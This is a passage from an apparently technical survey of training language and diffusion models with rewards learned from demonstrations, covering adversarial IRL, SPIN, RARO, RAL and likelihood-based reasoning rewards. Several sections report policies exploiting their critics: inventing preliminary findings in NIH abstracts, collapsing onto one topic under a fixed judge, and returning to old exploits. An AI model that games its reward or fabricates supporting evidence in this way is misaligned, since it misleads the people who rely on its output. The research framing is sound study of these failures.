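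RL moves the policy's outputs away from the examples the critic was trained on, so adversarial methods keep retraining the critic on the policy's latest outputs. If the critic were always optimal for the current policy, maximising its logit would minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, the reverse of the divergence that maximum likelihood minimises. Once the policy matches the demonstrations, however, the optimal critic outputs 1/2 for every answer, so every logit is zero and the reward no longer distinguishes between answers.

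### Adversarial networks, IRL and energy-based models

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator and a critic, usually called a discriminator, against each other in this way. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed how to keep the reward from vanishing when the policy's probabilities are known. They build those probabilities into the critic:

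$$D_\theta(y)=\frac{e^{r_\theta(y)}/Z}{e^{r_\theta(y)}/Z+\pi(y)}.$$

In practice this means subtracting $\log\pi(y)$ from the critic's logit. The critic is then optimal when $e^{r_\theta}/Z=p$, so the reward converges to $\log p$ plus a constant, regardless of the policy.

Training this GAN is equivalent to a sample-based form of maximum-entropy IRL. The value of $Z$ that minimises the critic's loss is an estimate of the normalising constant, and at that value the critic's gradient equals the IRL gradient. The policy minimises the average of $\log(1-D)-\log D$, which equals $\log\pi-r_\theta+\log Z$, so it maximises the reward plus an entropy bonus. The related energy-based model gives each output $y$ a probability proportional to $e^{-E(y)}$, so its energy function $E$ is the negative of the reward.

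All three need an estimate of $Z$, and an estimate from policy samples is very noisy if the policy misses outputs with high rewards. Finn and colleagues describe mixing the demonstrations into the samples to remedy this.

Adversarial training may still help language models, even though their likelihoods can be computed and maximized directly. Finn and colleagues argue that a scoring function is easier to make flexible than a generator. A limited generator trained by maximum likelihood has to cover all the data and may put much of its probability on nonsense between the common outputs. If a more flexible reward model is fitted to the data first, the same generator can then concentrate on outputs that score well, though with less variety.

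Earlier in 2016, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* had applied adversarial training to control problems. It trains a policy to minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two distributions, which describe how often the policy and the expert take each action in each state. This divergence is the sum of the KL divergences of each distribution from the average of the two. The method was designed to produce a policy, and *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that it deliberately bypasses recovering a reward and so offers no analysis of the reward it learns.

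### Early adversarial text generation

An image GAN can pass gradients from the critic back through the pixels, but a text GAN can't do the same through tokens because they are discrete choices. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the generator as a policy and the critic's score as its reward. The critic can score only complete sentences, so SeqGAN scores each word by having the generator finish the sentence several times from that point and averaging the critic's scores, as *Neural Text Generation* (2018) explains.

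When the critic becomes too good, it rejects everything the generator writes, and the reward no longer distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. The generator may also produce only a few safe patterns (mode collapse). *Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) addressed the first problem with a reward network that scores every word, and the second with an entropy bonus. Training alternated between the two networks and was most stable with ten rounds on the reward network for each round on the generator.

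An experiment on image captions measured quality by how much generated captions overlapped with real ones, and diversity by how well they covered the real ones. For two-word sequences, LeakGAN, a rival adversarial method, scored 0.91 on quality while real captions scored only 0.84, which suggests that LeakGAN was repeating safe phrases. On diversity, LeakGAN scored 0.79, compared with 0.87 for both the IRL method and real captions, 0.80 for maximum likelihood and 0.68 for SeqGAN.

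Comparisons like these were often unfair to models trained with maximum likelihood. *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020) cites work by Caccia and colleagues showing that many text GANs were compared with likelihood-trained models sampled at a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures, the likelihood-trained models offered a better trade-off between quality and diversity than many of the GANs.

TextGAIL starts from pretrained networks, with GPT-2 as the generator and RoBERTa, a model for classifying text, as the critic. The critic compares a generated text with the human text for the same prompt, which gives a more useful signal than judging each text alone. The generator learns with PPO, an RL algorithm that limits the size of each update. Up to 30% of its training examples are human texts with a fixed high reward.

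Pretraining alone did not make training stable. On a task of writing a sentence that contains three given words, SeqGAN with pretrained networks reached a perplexity of 140 (lower is better), compared with 14.9 for TextGAIL. TextGAIL's perplexity rose to 111 without PPO and to 133 without the human texts. Policy gradients are noisy, and here the reward also changes during training, so a few bad updates can ruin the generator before the critic corrects them.

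In human comparisons, TextGAIL beat a likelihood-trained GPT-2 by 60% to 35% on the three-word task and by 61% to 23% on story endings. When the models wrote captions or news without a prompt, they did not differ significantly. Wu and colleagues also tested the critic as a reward by using it to pick the sensible ending of a story. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the likelihood-trained model's probabilities and 51% for a critic without pretraining. Learning to distinguish human from machine text had therefore helped the critic recognise sensible endings, but this depended on RoBERTa's pretraining.

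### Alignment from Demonstrations

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) applied this approach to chat models and called it Alignment from Demonstrations. It sorts training methods by the divergence they minimise between the demonstrations, $p$, and the policy's complete answers, $\pi$. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$. Adversarial training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$ if the reward is the critic's logit, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence if the reward is $-\log(1-D)$. Both rewards increase with $D$, so they rank answers identically.

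Some methods train the critic once and then keep it fixed to avoid the instability and extra computation of adversarial training. The choice of positive and negative examples then matters a great deal.

| Reward model | Positive examples | Negative examples | What an ideal critic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Init-SFT | Fine-tuned model's answers | Initial model's answers | What fine-tuning changed |
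| Init-Demo | Demonstrations | Initial model's answers | Every difference between demonstrator and initial model |
| SFT-Demo | Demonstrations | Fine-tuned model's answers | What fine-tuning failed to copy |
| Preference-based | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | What annotators favoured |

When demonstrations are used as positives, the critic can learn differences in wording and format as well as in quality. Suppose 90% of demonstrations and 10% of model answers open with a certain phrase, while 60% of demonstrations and 50% of model answers give sound advice, independently of the phrase. The log ratio of demonstration to model probability is then 1.97 for an unsound answer with the phrase and −2.01 for a sound answer without it. A critic that gives these scores is classifying answers as well as possible, since the phrase is the best clue to who wrote them, but using its scores as a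 reward would teach the model to use the phrase.

Training the critic to tell the fine-tuned model's outputs from the initial model's reduces this problem, because both models come from the same network and have similar habits. By the density-ratio argument, the ideal critic for this pair computes $\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{init}}}$, an implicit reward that can be calculated directly from the two models' probabilities. Any advantage of a separate critic must therefore come from how it generalises. The critic also inherits any habits that fine-tuning copied from the demonstrations.

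The experiments used prompts from Anthropic's conversations about harmlessness and helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, so the reward model had to distinguish one language model's text from another's. The experiments trained GPT-2 on 25,600 demonstrations for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 42,700 for helpfulness. With fine-tuning alone, the models' responses scored higher than GPT-4's demonstrations on harmlessness, according to a separately trained reward model, but lower on helpfulness.

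Sun and van der Schaar tested their critics by best-of-N sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes N answers and the critic picks one. The Init-SFT critic did better than the two critics that used demonstrations as positives. GPT-4 then judged Init-SFT's picks against those of a preference-based reward model and against ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for Init-SFT.

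| Opponent | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-based reward model | 42 / 35 / 23 | 32 / 30 / 38 |
| Fine-tuned model without selection | 68 / 15 / 18 | 93 / 4 / 3 |

Without any preference labels, the critic did better than the preference-based reward model on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. However, GPT-4 judged models that had learned from its own answers, so it may have favoured its own style. The comparison with the preference-based reward model is fairer, because both reward models were used to choose among answers from the same fine-tuned model.

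### Self-play fine-tuning

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) does without a separate critic. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start from a fine-tuned model $\pi_0$. In round $t$, the current model $\pi_t$ writes an answer $y'$ to each training prompt, and the next model learns to prefer the demonstration $y$ by minimising

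$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer, the model's own answer as the rejected one, and the previous round's model as the reference. The log ratio inside it acts as the critic. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best solution is

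$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the model matches the distribution of the demonstrations after one round. With $\lambda=2$, the model in the three-answer example moves from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.605, 0.250, 0.145), about halfway to the experts' shares. In theory, training stops only when the model matches the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how well the model can perform.

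The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. Four rounds of SPIN on 50,000 UltraChat prompts raised the model's average score on six standard benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, while more epochs of ordinary fine-tuning added less than one point. After two rounds, the SPIN model outperformed a DPO model trained on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4.

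SPIN and ordinary fine-tuning both aim to match the demonstrations. To explain why SPIN should do better, Chen and colleagues point to a gap in quality between the demonstrations and the model's answers that remains after fine-tuning. SPIN targets this gap directly by lowering the probability of the model's own answers.

### Alternating between reward and policy

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* treats SPIN as a special case of maximum-likelihood IRL. Its implicit method, IRFT, substitutes the log ratio for the reward, which gives the gradient

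$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p,\;\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\Big].$$

As with other unrestricted rewards, this is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, because the fixed reference model contributes no gradient and the second term averages to zero over the model's own samples. IRFT can behave differently because it passes the gap between the two log ratios through a logistic function, which gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, and because it reuses samples from an earlier version of the model.

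Li and colleagues varied how often the model generates new samples, which SPIN does once per round of two epochs. They used a model similar to Chen and colleagues', with a starting average of 59.5 on the same six benchmarks. Two rounds of SPIN raised the average to 61.02. Generating new samples ten times over the same four epochs raised it to 61.03, and sixteen times raised it to only 60.25. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the best IRFT average was 37.7, compared with 37.3 for fine-tuning. These differences are too small to show that fresher samples help. SPIN gained 1.5 points after two rounds here, compared with about 4 in the original experiments.

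Their explicit method, RFT, trains a separate reward model. They kept only the preferred answers from Anthropic's dataset, chose the 10,000 that an existing reward model scored highest, and trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model and the Pythia policy on them. The existing reward model scored the policy's answers higher than those of a fine-tuned model. None of the methods were trained on the rejected answers, yet on held-out pairs both RFT and IRFT gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, on average. Fine-tuning gave the rejected answer a higher probability on average. RFT needs memory for two models and roughly twice the training time of fine-tuning, plus the time to generate answers.

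*From Demonstrations to Rewards* alternates between training the reward model and training the policy for several rounds. For summarisation, Zeng and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 10,000 summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter model as demonstrations. GPT-4o preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time after fine-tuning and 33% after the alternating rounds. The reward model's agreement with held-out human preferences also rose from round to round. But the large model had already learned from human preferences through RL, so the demonstrations contained information about those preferences.

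The chat experiments started from a Mistral model fine-tuned on UltraChat. In the policy step, the model generated 32 answers to each prompt and was trained with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The experiments tested the rewards on RewardBench, a set of pairwise choices like those in RM-Bench. SPIN's reward is its log ratio.

| Accuracy on RewardBench (%) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
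|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 26.8 | 43.8 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Separate reward model, round 1 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Separate reward model, round 2 | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

The separate reward model was far better on chat and reasoning, and nearly all of its gain came in the first round. The policies also improved most in the first round. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the starting model scored 5.4, and the alternating method raised this to 6.3 and then 6.6. SPIN reached 6.2 after one round but fell to 3.3 after the second. Chen and colleagues had seen steady gains with SPIN over four rounds, so the drop may be due more to this set-up than to SPIN itself.

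These reward models use the combination that Sun and van der Schaar warn against, with demonstrations as positives and a fine-tuned model's answers as negatives. They may have worked because training alternated between the critic and the policy. In the example of the opening phrase, once the policy also uses the phrase 90% of the time, the phrase no longer identifies the author, and the next critic has to rely on another difference, such as sound advice. In best-of-N sampling with a fixed critic, the policy does not change, so the phrase still identifies the author. This explanation is untested because neither group compared a fixed critic with a retrained one on the same data. It also requires a policy that can learn the demonstrator's style, and a small model may never copy a stronger one well enough for the critic to confuse the two.

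Accuracy fell only in the safety category, from 62% to 49%, which is no better than guessing. General dialogue contains few examples that a critic can use to learn when refusing is right. A safety variant from 2025 trains a separate reward model for each of seven categories of harm, using demonstrations balanced across the categories so that common hazards do not crowd out rare ones. During RL, it scales the rewards by difficulty, which it estimates from the similarity between texts and the gaps between the rewards of different answers. This directs more of the training towards cases the model still handles badly.

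## Learning a critic for reasoning from expert answers

In chat and summarisation, a demonstration shows everything the model has to write, but for other tasks it shows only the final result. A textbook may print the answer to a problem without the steps, and a published poem comes without its drafts. A reasoning model has to write intermediate steps before it answers, and many of these tasks have no verifier to check the result.

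### The missing chain of reasoning

Let $q$ be a question, $a$ the expert's answer and $z$ a chain of reasoning. The probability that the model gives the expert's answer is

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid q,z).$$

Maximum-likelihood training would raise this number, but the sum runs over every chain the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and chains of 2,048 tokens, it has $10^{10240}$ terms. Sampling a few chains doesn't help much if chains that lead to the expert's answer are rare.

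Fine-tuning on the answers alone avoids the sum by leaving out the chain of reasoning, but it can fail almost completely. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model this way to multiply four-digit numbers. The model got 0.5% of new products right, compared with 93.8% for RL with a verifier.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses inverse RL to learn a reward that depends on the question and the answer but not on the reasoning chain. The gradient of the likelihood with respect to the reward's parameters is then the usual difference between the average reward gradient on expert answers and the average on policy answers. Inverse RL therefore needs only samples, and the model can produce a policy answer by writing one chain and one answer.

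### A critic that compares two answers

Cai and colleagues' method, RARO, gets its reward from a critic. Their derivation is for a critic that sees one answer at a time and labels it "expert" or "policy". They found this version unstable, because the critic's labels become close to random as the policy improves.

The critic therefore sees two answers to the same question, one from the expert and one from the policy, without being told which is which. It reasons about them in writing and then picks one or declares a tie. On mathematical tasks, it receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0 for picking the policy's and 0.55 for a tie. The policy receives 1 if the critic picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise.

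With these rewards, a critic that is right with probability $p$ receives $p$ on average by choosing an answer, so it should declare a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. If both answers to a mathematics problem are correct, the critic has no basis for choosing between them and should declare a tie, which gives the policy a consistent reward of 0.6. Without the tie option, the policy would receive 1 or 0 at random for a correct answer.

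Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several chains and answers for each question.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's, and its verdict sets the policy's reward.
3. The critic also judges a training batch of pairs, half from the current round and half from a replay buffer that stores all earlier ones, and earns its own reward.
4. A single RL update trains both roles.

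One update trains both the policy and the critic because they are the same language model with different prompts. Sharing the weights saves memory, and learning to judge answers may help the model write them. The replay buffer stops the policy from returning to old exploits that the critic no longer detects.

### Results with and without a verifier

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four integers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. For poetry, the expert answers were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each poem. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except in the last column, which shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original.

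| | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| RL on the answer's likelihood | 2.2 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 49.3 | 3.9 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RL with a verifier | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 | – |

RARO nearly matched training with a verifier on Countdown, where checking an expression takes one line of arithmetic. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can require solving the problem, it achieved 55% to 60% of the improvement from training with a verifier at every model size. On Countdown, the RARO model also learned to search by trying combinations and rejecting those that came out too high or too low. With twice the token limit used in training, its accuracy rose to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model did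 not improve with a longer limit.

After training, the critic can still help choose among answers. For each DeepMath problem, the 7B model wrote 16 answers and the critic compared them in a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The same procedure did not improve the poems, whose win rate, as judged by GPT-5, stayed at 25.0%. Training on poetry was also less stable, with fluctuating rewards.

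Removing one component at a time from the 1.5B DeepMath model lowered its accuracy from 41.3% to:

- 35.4% without the replay buffer;
- 35.9% without written reasoning by the critic, which then declared a tie every time;
- 36.9% with a critic that sees one answer at a time;
- 38.6% without the tie option;
- 39.4% with separate networks for the two roles.

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the last two drops could be chance. The first two drops are more convincing, and they bring the model down to the level of fine-tuning. Even the full critic was far from a verifier. It eventually declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons, although the finished model answered only 41% of test questions correctly, so many of those ties probably involved wrong answers.

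A RARO training step took 15% longer than a step with a verifier on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because the critic has to learn to judge answers before its rewards can help train the model.

### What a model judge can show

GPT-5 was not the critic in the poetry experiment, so its verdicts show that the policy learned more than how to exploit its own critic. Readers might still disagree with those verdicts. GPT-5 also wrote the prompts, and it may have recognised some of the published poems.

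Bou and colleagues used both human and model judges on a different task. They trained a model to write abstracts for grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), given only the title. Judges saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to say which was generated. RL made this moderately harder for people and much harder for language models. People who had a biomedical PhD, or were studying for one, chose wrongly 44% of the time before RL and 55% after, which is no better than guessing. Five language models chose wrongly at most 4% of the time before RL and 35% on average after.

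Neither kind of judge measured whether the proposed research was good. The trained model's abstracts cited preliminary findings to support their hypotheses, as real abstracts do. Since the model was given only a title, it must have invented these findings. A critic that rewards resemblance to real abstracts encourages such invention because it can't check the findings against laboratory results.

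Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to write stories. One language model judged the stories during training, and a stronger one with a different prompt judged the final results. Using a second judge guards against a policy that exploits the quirks of one judge, but not against one that exploits preferences language models share.

### Can a critic learn what is correct?

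The NIH experiment used Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). Its judge is a separate network that can be much larger than the policy. The judge scores one answer at a time without generating any reasoning, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the answer having come from the reference set.

RAL therefore leaves out two features that RARO seemed to need. It probably still works partly because it uses the judge's probability, which is less noisy than the 1-or-0 verdict of RARO's single-answer critic. RAL also skips some of the judge's updates when the judge is winning too easily.

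Bou and colleagues tested it on three tasks that have a verifier, but used the verifier only for evaluation. In Countdown-Code, the model writes an arithmetic expression into a small program. In the third task, it works out a molecule's formula from a text description of the molecule's structure. The table gives the percentage of correct results.

| | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Molecular formulas |
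|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.5 | 44.9 | 94.5 |
| RAL, smaller judge | 86.1 (0.6B) | 71.8 (1.7B) | 77.3 (8B) |
| RAL, larger judge | 94.9 (4B) | 87.8 (32B) | 81.6 (32B) |
| RL with a verifier | 93.8 | 85.8 | 67.9 |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched the verifier on the first two tasks and beat it on the third, although it also trained for longer. A learned reward can beat an exact one because these methods all train the policy with GRPO, an RL algorithm that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, a verifier gives them all zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The judge tends to score a wrong answer higher if it is nearly right, so the model can still learn from that question. On molecular formulas, however, plain fine-tuning beat every RL method, so a critic isn't always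 the best choice for a task without a verifier.

Damani and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in Python programs. Their critic started as a copy of the model and compared the model's fixes with human ones. When the critic's score was the only reward, the model learned to make small edits, as people do, but did not fix more programs. When they multiplied the critic's score by a verifier's score (1 if the program passes its tests, 0 if not), accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. With the verifier alone, the model tended to rewrite whole programs.

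A critic can see the size of an edit directly, but it has to trace what a program does to tell whether the program works. The critic in this experiment picked up style, while RARO's critic and RAL's best judges picked up correctness. This may be because RARO's critic reasons and RAL's best judges are large, whereas this critic was no larger than the policy and wrote no reasoning. No one has yet tested a larger critic, or one that reasons, on the bug-fixing task.

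The critic also has to keep learning. In another test, Bou and colleagues replaced RAL's judge with a fixed model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and told it that the real abstracts came from biomedical papers. The policy's reward rose steadily, but 125 of its last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a judge that kept training, the abstracts became biomedical and stayed varied.

### Scoring the steps of the reasoning

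*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, which scores both the reasoning and the answer, whereas RARO and RAL score only the answer. R-AIRL requires experts' written reasoning as well as their answers.

Their critic is a classifier that can give a score at every token. They do not label texts by author, to discourage the critic from merely recognising the expert's style. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any policy solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are policy solutions with a different answer and copies of expert solutions with errors inserted. The reward is the critic's logit. A sparse reward uses the score at the last token, an interval reward uses one score every 15 tokens, and a dense reward uses the score at every token.

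Labelling reasoning by whether its final answer matches the expert's reintroduces much of the information a verifier would provide, because verifiers for short answers usually check them against a reference. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8k, accuracy was 56% when the labels used agreement with the expert's answer and 31% when they ignored it.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8k in per cent for three larger experiments.

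| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert solutions | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
| R-AIRL, sparse | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| R-AIRL, interval | 78.8 | 67.6 | 87.8 |
| R-AIRL, dense | 38.4 | 64.6 | 89.6 |
| RL with a verifier | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

Across these experiments and six more on medical and general science questions, the sparse reward beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. Outside GSM8k, its gains were under 2 points, within the margin of error.

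In training, R-AIRL averages the token scores over a solution and reinforces every token by the same amount. It therefore doesn't use dense rewards to teach the model which step went wrong, though in principle they should help with this. With this averaging, the extra scores mostly add noise. For example, if a 45-token solution goes wrong at the end and its three interval scores are 1, 1 and −2, the interval reward is 0. The sparse reward is −2, which better reflects that the solution is wrong.

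The scores also help to choose among finished solutions. When the critic picked the best of 16, accuracy was higher than with a random choice in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, for the Qwen2.5 model that dense rewards had damaged, but its accuracy still reached only 55.7%. The best Qwen2.5 model gained 3 points. More usefully, interval critics trained with other models, and often on other subjects, also raised accuracy when choosing among a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model's solutions. They did so in all 18 combinations tested, by up to 13 points.

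To test whether the critic can locate errors, Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8k solution and looked for the sharpest fall in the reward. With Llama and interval rewards, the fall came within seven tokens of the error 86.1% of the time, but chance would give 56%. The dense critic's result is stronger, because the fall came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, against 12% by chance. Both tests used the kinds of error that the researchers had inserted into the critic's training data. The researchers give examples but no success rate for mistakes that models make by themselves.

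### Rewarding reasoning that makes the answer probable

A simpler approach trains no critic. After the model has written a chain, one can replace its answer with the expert's answer $a^*$ and compute how probable the model finds it. Chains that make $a^*$ more probable earn a higher reward. The main variants are

$$\pi(a^*\mid q,z),\qquad \log\pi(a^*\mid q,z),\qquad \frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t}\pi(a^*_t\mid q,z,a^*_{<t}).$$

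The first, used by VeriFree, is the probability that the model would give exactly the expert's answer after this chain of reasoning. It has the same expected value as the reward from a verifier that accepts only that answer, but it avoids the noise of sampling an answer.

The third variant, from *RLPR* (2025), averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, because the product is too sensitive to wording. Suppose the expert's answer has five tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9. The product is 0.59 and the average is 0.90. If the expert had replaced one token with a synonym to which the model gives probability 0.01, the product would fall to 0.007, but the average would fall only to 0.72.

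The logarithm changes what the model learns. Suppose experts answer A 60% of the time and B 40%. Under the first reward, a model that always answers A gets an average reward of 0.6, while one that matches the experts' proportions gets $0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$. With the logarithm, matching those proportions is best, as in ordinary likelihood training. The log-probability averaged over chains is a lower bound on the intractable log-likelihood, but the bound can be loose. If two equally likely chains give the expert's answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, the true log-likelihood is −0.80, while the average of the two logs is −3.51. JEPO, another variant, tightens the bound by averaging the answer's probability over several chains before taking the logarithm.

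*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. With short answers, all of them worked. On the MATH benchmark, Llama reached 43.3% with the log-probability, 44.2% with the plain probability and 42.7% with a verifier, while fine-tuning without reasoning gave 14.4%. The perplexity of the reference answers was 2.2 with the log-probability, 7.1 with the plain probability and 13.9 with the verifier. This fits the A and B example, since the plain probability and the verifier push the model to commit to one answer. However, the log-probability reward did worse than the verifier when the model sampled its answers instead of taking the likeliest token each time, with 34.7% right compared with 41.4%.

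With long answers, none of these rewards produced useful reasoning. On mathematical proofs, the plain probability was so close to zero that Llama learned nothing. The log-probability reward gave the same perplexity as fine-tuning, 3.04, but the model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, most of them formatting. Before training, shorter chains tended to come with more probable answers, so RL favoured shorter chains until almost nothing was left. Kwiatkowski and colleagues used penalties to keep the chains long, but the results got worse. They note that JEPO's developers eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, with about ten times as much training.

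This approach is the "RL on the answer's likelihood" that RARO beat, but part of that comparison put it at a disadvantage. Cai and colleagues tried two variants, one of which gave the same minimum reward to every answer with a log-probability below −10. A 100-token poem falls below that limit even if each token has probability 0.9, so almost every chain would have earned the same reward. The other variant, based on perplexity, had no such limit. The approach has a different problem on Countdown, where many expressions can make 24 but a likelihood reward credits only the expert's, while RARO's critic can accept any of them.

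More recent methods try to get more detail from the same quantity. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses the log-likelihood for a finer signal than a verifier's 1 or 0. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recomputes it after every step of the chain, which requires about 80 evaluations for eight chains of ten steps. For open-ended tasks, *OPERA* (2026) counts the self-reflection steps that make the reference response more probable, regardless of how much, so a model gains nothing extra from a few large jumps. Direct Reasoning Optimization, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it, gives more weight to the reference tokens whose probabilities vary most from chain to chain. Most tokens in a long answer are predictable whatever the reasoning, and the weighting keeps them from obscuring the few that depend on it.

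### Predicting the next sentence of ordinary text

Any text can supply reference answers if the question is what comes next. An early version, Reinforcement Pre-Training, has the model reason before it predicts the next token and rewards a correct prediction. (*LoopRPT* (2026) adapts this to models that refine an internal state several times instead of writing their reasoning down.)

*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict whole sentences. The model reads a passage, reasons and writes the next sentence. A second language model compares this with the real continuation and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning matches and 0 if not. In a variant, the model fills in a missing sentence using the text on both sides. The training text came from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers, with selected questions and answers added for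 mathematics.

Before this training, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to follow instructions. RL on text then raised its accuracy from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. It also improved the results of later RL with a verifier, which reached 29.9% on the AIME, compared with 27.6% without the RL on text. These results compare the trained model with its starting point. It would be better to compare it with a model given ordinary next-token training on the same text, because that would separate the benefit of reasoning from the benefit of the extra data.

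*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that predicting text is a poor substitute for a verifiable task, because a passage can continue in many valid ways. The model gets no reward for a good sentence that the author didn't write. As in the example with A and B, a reward for matching also favours the most likely continuation over the range of things people write. This does little harm when the passage nearly determines the next sentence, as in a worked calculation, but it does much more harm in a story.

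## Rewards for image generation learned from images

A diffusion model can learn from demonstrations of every step, unlike a reasoning model that has only expert answers to learn from. Adding noise to a real image, usually over about a thousand small steps, creates a path that the model learns to follow in reverse. Each step takes a full run of the network, so users want an image in ten steps or fewer, but imitation works badly when the steps are that large.

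### Why imitation needs small steps

At each step, a diffusion model draws a cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution. When the step removes only a little noise, the distribution of plausible cleaner images is nearly Gaussian, so the model can match it. But if the step removes a lot of noise, many quite different images could have produced the noisy one, and no single Gaussian fits them all.

Suppose an "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the model has to produce it from pure noise in one step. The noising process pairs every noise value with both numbers equally often, so the Gaussian that best imitates it has mean 0 and variance 1. Its most likely output is 0, which never occurs in the data. But a one-step generator can be nearly perfect if it turns positive noise into +1 and negative noise into −1, with almost no added randomness. Imitation can't find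 this rule because the pairs it learns from don't follow it. A reward on the finished number can lead to it, because the reward depends only on that number and not on how the model produced it.

Fan and Lee (2023), in *Optimizing DDPM Sampling with Shortcut Fine-Tuning*, call such a route a shortcut. Their method, SFT-PG, looks for one by training a critic $f$ to score real images, with distribution $p$, above the generator's images, with distribution $\pi$:

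$$\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[f(x)].$$

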